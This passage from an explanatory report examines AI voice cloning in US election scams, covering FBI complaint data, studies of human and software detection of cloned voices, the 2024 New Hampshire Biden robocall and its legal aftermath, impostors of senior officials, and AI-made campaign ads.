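| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503.4 million | 609 | $3.7 million |
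| Identity theft | 31,675 | $185.8 million | 460 | $1.6 million |
| Charity | 662 | $7.9 million | 19 | $0.5 million |

Complaints that mention AI accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud made up about 71% of the AI-related losses, so the campaign investment pool seems a more natural use for AI than the other three frauds.

None of these categories is specific to elections. IC3 assigns each complaint a single crime type, and none of the types fits a false PAC neatly. The charity category covers donations to supposed charities, and government impersonation covers people who pose as officials. A complaint about a candidate's cloned voice could be filed under either of these, phishing or "other", and readers could not identify it in the published totals.

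Government impersonation is still a useful comparison because it also depends on a false identity and, as the FBI wrote in September 2026, scammers make most of their first contacts by phone. Yet only 0.8% of the complaints mention AI, possibly because these scammers rarely need to copy a real person. Someone who threatens a victim with arrest can invent a police officer, whose voice the victim has never heard. The figure may also be low because victims do not recognise synthetic voices.

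The FBI counted 17,367 complaints about this crime in 2024 and 32,424 in 2025, a rise of 87%. Losses rose by 97%, from $405.6 million to $797.9 million. Government Executive (2026) reported that complaints "nearly doubled", while *Scammers are raking in millions by impersonating U.S. government officials* (Nickel) gave a rise of nearly 50%. The lower number may have come from dividing the increase by the 2025 total instead of the 2024 total, which gives 46%.

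The AI figures are imprecise because IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" when it mentions AI. The figures can therefore include people who wrongly suspect AI and leave out people who never noticed it. The label also covers chatbot text and fake images as well as voices. The closest figure for voice cloning is the more than $5 million lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. The FBI discusses these scams in its chapter on AI but does not make clear whether every caller in that total used a cloned voice.

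Investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, while complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $632 million. The FBI infers from this gap that AI is more common than complaints suggest and that many victims do not realise how far it is involved. This is plausible, but the gap would also appear if most investment scammers did not use AI.

Many victims also never report a fraud. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates that true losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion, over seven times the FBI's total. It estimates losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation seems to have used the same multiplier throughout, so its estimates cannot show whether victims of AI fraud report it less often than victims of other fraud.

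Small political donations are probably among the losses that people report least. The average loss per complaint to IC3 was $20,699, and someone who gave $50 to a fake PAC has much less reason to fill in a federal form, even after discovering the fraud. A scammer who takes small sums from many people could therefore make a lot of money while barely affecting the FBI's figures.

### The search for a documented case

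There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 of someone cloning a candidate's voice to collect donations or voters' data. A brief search of news reports could easily miss a local case, and investigators may have found some since the vote on 3 November. The known impersonators of senior officials had other aims. For example, the criminals who posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio were after government secrets, according to Nickel.

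The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against fraud by mass robocall than against small operations. A robocall that reaches millions of phones also reaches reporters, call-blocking companies and the candidate's staff. When Tunstall's PAC used Trump's voice, the call-blocking company Nomorobo had data on the calls, CNN reviewed recordings, and the Trump campaign disowned the PAC. A cloned-voice donation fraud of that size would probably have left similar traces.

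A scammer who called a few hundred supporters of one House candidate would leave few recordings, because most people do not record their calls. A victim who became suspicious could only describe the voice to the police from memory, and the campaign might never hear of the calls.

The FBI published IC3's 2025 figures in April 2026, so the figures for the midterm year will probably appear in spring 2027. They will not show election frauds separately unless IC3 adds a category for them.

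## Whether people or software can tell a clone from the real voice

In its October warning, the FBI wrote that realistic AI output makes election scams harder for victims to detect. A cloned voice may be detectable because it doesn't quite match the candidate's, or because it sounds synthetic even when the match is good. Researchers test these cues separately, asking some listeners who is speaking and others whether the speaker is human.

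### Does it sound like the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They asked 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices were synthetic, whether pairs of clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices.

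Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, cloned the voices of 100 public figures, who are a closer match to candidates. Their 1,290 listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of responses, but they accepted a second real recording of the speaker in only 69%. When the two clips came from a single recording, acceptance rose to 91%.

People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners often mistake the difference for a change of speaker. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, because Barrington and colleagues' speakers all recorded themselves through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took their clips from various interviews and podcasts. A voter who thinks a senator sounds slightly off on the phone has only weak evidence of a fake, since the real senator might sound off too.

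### Does it sound human?

Barrington and colleagues also played single clips to 300 more listeners, who labelled each one real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 50 people in Britain, using 40 real voices and ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers. They then repeated the task with 50 new listeners and added 40 voices that ElevenLabs had invented.

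*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest test, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments of real speech and of clips from 138 speech systems. Guessing would give about 50% in every cell of the table.

| Test | Correct on synthetic voices | Correct on real voices |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 42% | 62% |
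| Lavan and colleagues, clones after adding invented voices | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 61% | 64% |

The British listeners were close to guessing. In their first test they labelled 62% of the real voices as human, but also 58% of the clones. Psychologists summarise such results with a sensitivity score,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

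where $H$ is the share of real voices that a listener labels human, $F$ is the share of clones that the listener labels human, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that the listener cannot tell the two apart. The average was 0.10 in the first test and 0.13 in the second.

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study did better, possibly because they heard more natural speech. Some of the clips were spontaneous answers to questions, and the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud and removed breaths and other noises from the recordings. A polished campaign message is more like Lavan and colleagues' recordings, so a listener would have fewer clues.

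The two larger comparisons between types of synthetic voice support the FBI's claim that realism makes detection harder. In the second British test, listeners labelled 70% of the clones as human but only 39% of the invented voices. In the online game, players detected 75% of clips from an older type of speech system, compared with 61% of those from commercial services. But none of these experiments involved asking anyone for money, so they do not show how much more money a scam makes with a more realistic voice.

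Müller and Choong also compared their results with a 2021 version of the game. Players' accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. The two games used different recordings, which could account for part of the fall. Still, players in 2026 called more than a third of the real clips fake, and voters might similarly doubt a genuine call from a candidate.

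*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these recent experiments that used the words of a scam. Two human speakers and two AI voices that were not clones read the same openings of fraudulent calls about banks, taxes and prizes. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Because the experiment used so few voices, the low score may owe a lot to the particular ones chosen.

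The listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI clips also contained. This is a problem for the FBI's 2024 advice to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice. Barrington and colleagues found that their least accurate listeners often relied on breathing, and that background noise, another popular clue, had no significant effect on accuracy.

Practice helps a little at best. Players of the online game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not help them identify it.

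### Phone lines, short messages and familiar voices

A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. That is enough to understand speech, but it removes much of the detail in breaths and in sounds such as "s". A clone with flaws in the missing frequencies would therefore sound more realistic on the phone than on headphones. But the real voice loses detail too, so a listener might become more suspicious of both. None of the experiments above sent its clips through a phone line, so it is unknown whether a phone line makes clones harder or easier to detect, or by how much.

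Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were slightly more accurate on longer clips and also did better with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

A thirty-second campaign message is much longer than the clips in the main experiment, which averaged about five seconds. It is also scripted, which would make it harder to tell whether the voice is real. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking an unknown caller open-ended questions to draw out more speech. This doesn't work with a recording, and their experiments did not include a live conversation.

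It is less clear whether knowing a voice helps listeners spot a clone. Someone who has heard a candidate for years may notice a wrong rhythm, but may also recognise the voice at once and stop listening critically. Lavan and colleagues used only unfamiliar speakers and thought that people who knew a speaker might do better. Tang and Groh asked listeners to name each public figure, and listeners chose the right name in about a fifth of trials. Tang and Groh do not report separately how often listeners accepted a clone in those trials.

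In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies of human listeners, many of which found accuracies between 60% and 80%. In one of these studies, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. This limited evidence suggests that knowing the speaker offers little protection.

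Gohsen and colleagues also tested distraction, since people usually pay less attention to a phone call than to an experiment. Their 30 participants listened to real and cloned newsreaders, sometimes while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate. This result does not support the idea that mild distraction makes clones convincing, though a voter who is cooking or driving may be more distracted than the participants were.

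### How detection software works

A detector first converts a recording into features, numbers that describe the signal. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft compared three detectors. One uses the energy in 64 frequency bands from moment to moment. The other two take their features from a large model already trained on ordinary speech.

A classifier then turns the features into a score. Its developers train it on thousands of clips labelled real or fake, adjusting it until fakes tend to score higher than real clips. The user picks a threshold, and the software flags every clip that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech.

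If $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold, the two kinds of error are

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{real}), \qquad \text{miss rate} = P(s < \tau \mid \text{fake})$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% flags 5% of real clips as fake and misses 5% of fakes.

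Researchers like the equal error rate because it reduces a detector's performance to one number, but few users would choose the setting where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. A phone company that screens millions of genuine calls needs a much lower false alarm rate and has to accept more misses. On most of the *ASVspoof 5* benchmark, one of the Microsoft detectors had an equal error rate of 3.8%. When the team set the threshold to flag 1% of real speech, the detector missed 33.8% of the fakes.

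### Laboratory tests and recordings from real use

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest edition, which uses speech from far more people and recording conditions than earlier ones. Volunteers contributed the synthetic speech and altered some clips to fool detectors. The final test contains 16 kinds of attack, and the organisers compressed recordings in various ways to imitate transmission and storage.

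Error rates on this test have fallen sharply. A system from Reality Defender had an equal error rate of 5.5% in 2024. Neural Defend reports that its own detector, ARCAS 290M, had reached 0.14% by 2026 (*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026).

Good laboratory scores have been misleading before. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) tested detectors on recordings from real use and found that their equal error rates typically rose by 200 to 1,000 percent. Adding laboratory speech to one detector's training did not help. A detector learns whatever separates real training clips from fake ones, which may be an accident of how the clips were made, such as the pattern of silences.

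In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio that circulated in 2024. Most of their material came from social media or from people who had asked TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service, whether a recording was real. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Freely available audio detectors had an AUC 48% lower on this audio than on the tests their developers had used.

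Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy on the benchmark, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The benchmark's recordings were submitted for checking, often by people who could not judge them themselves, so they are probably harder than an average sample of fakes. But when no source settled whether a recording was fake, Chandra and colleagues labelled it fake only if two commercial detectors agreed, which may have inflated the commercial detectors' scores.

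Those results are for detectors from late 2024. Podonos runs a more recent leaderboard and keeps the correct answers private. Its test has 4,524 English clips, half of them generated by about 25 current speech systems. Selvarajan and colleagues report that the detector ARCAS made three errors in the October 2026 ranking. Thirteen of the 28 detectors were at least 95% accurate, compared with two of eight in May.

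The products still differed widely. Among the commercial detectors, Hive missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender flagged as synthetic 53.7% of the real clips it accepted for analysis. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, so a voter who used a free one might do no better than chance.

The near-perfect scores apply to clean audio, because Podonos took its real speech from three established collections of clear recordings. It later released the clips in two versions that imitate phone calls, but had published no results for them by the end of October.

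### Detection on telephone calls

The best evidence on phone calls comes from Delgado and colleagues, who had 80 people in various countries act out genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. The fake voices came from ten speech systems. Some participants fed the synthetic voice directly into the phone, while others played it through a loudspeaker. The detectors had not been trained on any of these calls.

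With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real speech, the best detector caught 89.4% of fake voices fed directly into the phone. The best result for fake voices played through a loudspeaker was 76.3%. A robocall system doesn't need a loudspeaker, so the higher figure is more relevant to mass campaign calls. Detectors trained only on standard research data did far worse, and adding realistic phone recordings to the training data helped more than using a much larger model.

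A live call also leaves little time for a decision. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most detectors are designed to analyse a complete recording. Delgado and colleagues partly dealt with this by averaging their phone results over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. Their figures are encouraging, but they come from bank calls and from speech systems available by 2025.

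### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose voters receive 10,000 campaign calls, 50 of which are scams that use a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of the clones but wrongly flags 10% of the real calls. It would flag 45 clones and 995 of the 9,950 real calls, so only about 4% of its 1,040 alarms would be right.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

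$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of calls that are clones, $d$ is the share of clones that the detector catches and $f$ is its false alarm rate. The table applies this to the same 10,000 calls, using error rates from the tests above.

| Who or what judges the calls | Clones flagged | Real calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 45 | 995 | 4% |
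| Listeners as accurate as those of Barrington and colleagues | 30 | 3,244 | 1% |
| Best phone detector of Delgado and colleagues, direct feed | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| ARCAS, if it did as well on calls as on the Podonos clips | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The Microsoft phone detector catches as many clones as the detector in the example, but it is far more useful because it raises a tenth as many false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common clones are. If just 5 of the 10,000 calls were clones, only a third of the alarms would be correct, even with ARCAS.

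A call that passes the check is very likely to be real, but it was very likely to be real anyway. In the example, 99.5% of all calls are genuine, compared with 99.94% of those the detector does not flag.

False alarms do more harm if the software blocks calls than if it only displays a warning. A voter who sees a warning can look up the campaign's number, which takes about a minute. If the example detector blocked every call it flagged, it would stop nearly a thousand genuine campaign calls along with 45 scams. Barrington and colleagues add that screening live calls raises serious privacy concerns, because the software has to analyse what people say.

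### Audio watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the company generating the speech adds to the sound. Listeners cannot hear it, but matching software can find it, which removes some of the guesswork from identifying a clone. Real speech does not contain the pattern, so false alarms should be rare.

Watermarking works only if the tool that made the clone adds a watermark. Barrington and colleagues expect that scammers would move to services that do not add one, and someone who runs a downloaded model can remove the code that does. A voter therefore cannot conclude that a voice is real because it has no watermark. The phone company or handset would also need software that can read the watermarks of many tools.

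A mark can also disappear before the audio reaches the listener. Phone systems compress speech by discarding detail that people barely notice, such as an inaudible pattern. A traditional line would remove any part of the mark above 3,400 hertz. Editing the clip, adding noise or playing it through a loudspeaker could damage the rest. Developers can design marks to survive some of these changes, but a mark that works in a downloaded file may still fail on a call.

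### Synthetic speech and fraud

Even when a detector or watermark correctly shows that a voice is synthetic, it cannot show that the call is fraudulent, because lawful campaigns may also use synthetic voices. For example, a candidate might approve a clone of their own voice to deliver a message in Spanish.

Suppose 500 of the 9,950 legitimate calls in the example used such an approved voice. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag those 500 along with the 50 scams, so only 9% of its alarms would be for scams. It would also miss every scam that used a human caller or, like Tunstall's robocalls, a genuine recording.

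## Earlier cloned voices in US politics, 2023 to 2026

The FBI's October 2026 warning cites no specific cases, but earlier voice clones of US politicians have been documented. The best documented is a January 2024 robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Joe Biden. Investigators obtained the emails, the payment record and a long interview with the man who ordered it.

### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

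On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a recorded call in a voice like Biden's. The voice used one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". It claimed their votes would make a difference "in November, not this Tuesday". People who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

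Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services and broadcasting, described how he did it in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer wrote the script himself and included the word "malarkey" because it gets people's attention. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew AI tools. The magician made the recording on ElevenLabs' website and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

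Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He sent it the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and the phone number to display as the caller's. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas company with the same owners. Life passed the calls to telephone companies, including Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the phone network.

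WBUR (2024) reported early estimates of 5,000 to 25,000 recipients. Life's records later showed 9,581 calls, the last of them at 7:12 pm. If the calls began at 6:15, as Kramer had asked, the companies placed almost 170 a minute.

The caller ID showed the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, according to Fortune (2024). Biden had kept his name off the New Hampshire ballot, and Sullivan was helping to run a campaign that asked Democrats to write it in. Kramer told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire area code because people there are more likely to answer a local call. He also wanted a number linked to the write-in campaign, and he found Sullivan's in her PAC's filings with the Federal Election Commission.

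Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence, the only one not in the cloned voice, that told recipients to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. The false number made the cloned voice more believable, since anyone who looked it up could have found a real Biden supporter.

### How investigators traced the call

Investigators can trace a call without the displayed number by asking each phone company which company handed it the call, and working backwards. Kramer had wrongly told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the caller ID was false. By 31 January, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that does this tracing for the phone industry, had identified Lingo as the starting point for some of the calls. Lingo named Life as its customer, and Life's records led investigators to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer.

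On 6 February the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) took action against Life, and the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. Neither agency had publicly named Kramer by then. On 23 February the magician told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer, who had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted his role three days later.

Three pieces of evidence identify the cloning tool as ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for phone calls, analysed the recording and concluded that it came from that software. Two weeks before the magician came forward, Michigan Public (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that ElevenLabs had banned the account involved. The magician then confirmed Pindrop's conclusion himself. In this case, outsiders can check a detection company's conclusion about a real recording against the word of the person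 who made it, which is rarely possible.

The robocalls were exposed without detection software, when a man who had just received one rang Sullivan at about 6:17 pm, two minutes after they were due to start. Sullivan received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers by about 8 pm. Sullivan reported the robocalls to the state attorney general on Monday morning, and by 10:28 Kramer had texted the magician a link to a news article about them, with the comment "Shhhhhhh".

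### Whether the call kept anyone from voting

No published evidence shows how many people stayed home because of the call, and Kramer disputes that it affected turnout at all. Turnout figures cannot show whether it did. About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary. If one call in twenty had kept somebody from voting, the primary would have lost about 480 votes, or 0.4%, too few to distinguish from the ordinary variation between elections. The call could not have changed the winner, because Biden's lead over Representative Dean Phillips was more than five times the number of calls.

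There is also little evidence on whether recipients believed the voice. When Sullivan returned one of the calls, a woman told her that President Biden had rung and asked her to take her name off the list. The woman may have been fooled, or she may just have been describing the message. Three other recipients later sued Kramer. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three realised the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. They are not a representative sample, because a voter who believed the message and stayed at home might never learn that there were grounds to sue.

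The best-documented harm is the work it took to correct the message. Sullivan spent the rest of Sunday evening and all of Monday on it. The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation that helps people register and vote, spent money and staff time telling voters that they could vote in the primary and still vote in November.

The FCC did not have to show that anyone was deceived, because the law on false caller ID requires only the intent to defraud or cause harm. Common-law fraud requires a false statement about something important, which the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive, and on which somebody then acts. The evidence cannot show whether anyone acted on the false statement in this case.

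### The penalties, the acquittal and the voters' lawsuit

The robocall led to cases before the FCC, a criminal court and a federal civil court.

| Case | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC against Lingo | Rules on vouching for caller ID | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquitted on all 22 charges, June 2025 |
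| Voters and the League against three companies | Voting, robocall and state election laws | Settled, 2025 |
| Voters and the League against Kramer | The same laws | Default judgment with damages and an injunction, late 2025 |

Both FCC penalties were for false caller ID rather than the cloned voice, as the law firm Cooley points out in *FCC proposes big fines for robocall violations* (2024). Kramer would have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC did not rule that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices until 8 February 2024, after the calls.

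The FCC started from $1,000 a call and doubled it because of the seriousness of the offence. It applied the result only to the calls it had individually verified:

$$3{,}000 \times \$1{,}000 \times 2 = \$6{,}000{,}000$$

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost Kramer about $19.2 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) explains that Lingo erred by transmitting the calls without the proper attestation, a phone company's statement of how sure it is that a caller may use a number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million. Lingo, which had said it followed all the rules and had no part in producing the calls, also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

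Kramer never gave the FCC a substantive answer, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. CyberScoop reported in September 2024 that he had 30 days to pay, after which the Justice Department would collect the money. There appears to be no public report since then that he has paid or that the department has sued him.

Collecting the fine would now take a full court case. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on how the FCC can enforce its fines. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes an FCC fine as an initial, non-binding finding in *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). If the person fined does not pay, the Justice Department has to prove the case from the beginning in a federal district court. The government would have strong evidence, since Kramer told investigators in a recorded interview that he chose Sullivan's number deliberately.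 But almost three years after the calls, the largest penalty in the case is still a non-binding finding.

The criminal trial took place in Belknap County. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that Kramer faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He admitted organising the call but argued that neither law applied to it.

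His lawyers answered the voter suppression charges by arguing that the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the calendar and had not approved the vote. They answered the impersonation charges by arguing that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Ramer infers from the verdict that the jurors "apparently agreed", but they may have had other reasons. The arguments depend on an unusual primary and would not help somebody who cloned the voice of a candidate on the ballot and used the candidate's name.

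Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI, and called the robocall "my one good deed this year". His conduct fits this poorly, because someone who wants to give a warning has a reason to explain it soon afterwards, and Kramer kept quiet for five weeks and spoke only after the magician had exposed him. There is no proof of another motive. The campaign of Phillips, Biden's challenger, had hired Kramer to get Phillips onto the ballot in two other states, but NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reports that Phillips denied any knowledge of the scheme and disavowed it. Kramer also said that the campaign knew nothing.

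The voters' lawsuit succeeded although the prosecution had failed, partly because a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The three voters and the League sued in March 2024 under the Voting Rights Act, two state laws on political calls, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 law that restricts calls using artificial or recorded voices. Two of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but it refused in March 2025, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs. All three companies then settled. Life and Voice Broadcasting both accepted that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters.

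Kramer did not respond to the suit or attend the hearing. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended damages of $7,500 for each of the three voters, or $22,500 in total. Each voter's amount was the sum of $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge then entered judgment on all four claims and permanently barred Kramer from making similar calls nationwide.

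The judgment is a weaker precedent than the plaintiffs suggested when they called it critical in a statement published by the League of Women Voters. Because Kramer never appeared, the court accepted the factual claims against him as true and heard no argument from his side. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private individuals may sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the plaintiffs used. Other courts disagree on that point, and a defendant with a lawyer could contest it.

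### Other clones in the 2023 and 2024 elections

Shortly before the first round of Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, a Twitter account posing as a local news outlet posted a recording in the voice of Paul Vallas, one of the leading candidates. In the recording, he seemed to play down killings by police. Vallas's campaign denounced it as a fake and the account removed it, but thousands of people had already heard it. Vallas came first in that round and lost the runoff in April. No evidence links either result to the recording, and nobody has publicly identified who made it.

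In July 2023, Never Back Down, a super PAC that supported Ron DeSantis for president, used an AI version of Donald Trump's voice in an Iowa advertisement to deliver an attack on Kim Reynolds, the state's popular Republican governor. Trump had written the words in a social media post but had never spoken them, so the advertisement misled listeners about how he had made the attack, though not about his opinion of Reynolds. It could also pass a basic fact-check, because a search for the words would show that they were his.

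A May 2024 robocall in Idaho is closer to the New Hampshire case. It used the voice of state senator Chuck Winder for statements he had not made and went out in his district before the Republican primary, according to Local News 8's *Deepfake call targets Idaho senator and other state officials* (2024). Winder blamed an out-of-state group and said that deepfakes had also targeted two state representatives. He lost the primary, but that alone does not show whether the call affected the result. The case received far less attention than New Hampshire's, but it shows that state legislators were also targets by 2024.

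The cloned voice that reached the most people was in a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, took images from the real video and replaced the narration with an imitation of Harris's voice that described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and it passed 100 million views by X's count. Many viewers surely recognised the parody from the words alone, but a label is easily lost when it is in the text beside a recording rather than in the recording itself. California adopted new deepfake laws soon afterwards, and Kohls challenged them in court.

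### Impostors who posed as Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio

In 2025, impostors used the voices of senior officials for purposes closer to fraud, according to the FBI and press reports. On 15 May the FBI warned that, since April, someone had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors built up trust, then sent a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service but could give them access to the target's personal accounts. Each account they broke into gave them the owner's contacts as new targets, whom they could approach in the owner's name.

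Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that federal investigators were looking into someone who had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Senators, governors and business executives had received messages or calls, and some had heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impostor asked one person for a list of people the president might pardon and another for a cash transfer. Wiles told associates that someone had got into the contacts on her personal phone.

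Some of the lawmakers became suspicious when the caller asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. What the caller said also revealed the impostor in the case of the New York grandmother and her false grandson.

In June 2025 someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal. A State Department cable identified the targets as three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voice messages. The department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts. A US official told the Associated Press the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

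In its follow-up alert of 19 December 2025, the FBI said this kind of impersonation began in 2023, whereas its May alert had given April 2025. The bureau may have learned of the older cases only after its first warning prompted people to report them, or it may have connected complaints it already had. Either way, about two years passed before the FBI warned the public about the impostors, even though their targets had assistants, security staff and a direct line to the authorities. Similar calls to ordinary donors would probably take at least as long to attract attention.

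Neither alert shows that this fraud requires a cloned voice. The impostors sent both voice messages and ordinary texts, and the FBI has not published how often each kind worked.

### AI voices in campaign advertisements

By 2026, campaigns were openly attributing invented speech to their opponents. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent subject. In March the Republicans' national Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI version of Talarico spoke to the camera. KEYT reported that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small text in a corner, at first for about three seconds. In June PolitiFact examined six ads by the group Citizens for Sanity that also attributed to Talarico words he had not said. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran a similar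 ad that combined real statements with inaccurate ones.

Such a mixture is harder to rebut than a complete invention, because the target has to explain which parts are false, which confirms that the rest is true.

Other campaigns invented whole statements. In August, Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin posted a video in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, seemed to say she wanted to take advantage of as much corruption as possible. Cooke's lawyers later demanded that he stop. In Georgia, Representative Mike Collins's campaign made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to boast of voting to keep the government shut down, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The Express Tribune also reported that a local Republican committee in Virginia inserted false remarks into real footage of a speech by Governor Abigail Spanberger.

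By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 33 ads made or altered with AI, 20 of which had first appeared since the start of April, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. The total reached 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October it was 220, with more than $137 million spent, 88% of it by Republican-affiliated sponsors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

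These numbers are weak evidence about cloned voices. They include advertisements that used AI only for background images, and the spending figures cover the cost of showing the whole advertisement, however small AI's part in it. The researchers found their examples through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring for AI visuals and deepfake videos. All three methods could easily miss a radio advertisement with a good clone and no disclaimer. The researchers describe their figures as an undercount for AI as a whole, and the undercount is probably worse for sound than for pictures.

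Disclosure seems to have become rarer as the ads multiplied. In May, 48% of the ads the project had found carried an AI disclaimer. In October, more than 70% of the videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The fall may have occurred because sponsors stopped labelling their ads or because the researchers got better at finding unlabelled ones.

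Even a clear label on a video protects only people who see the picture. Someone could extract the audio, which would have no label, and play the candidate's voice over the phone.

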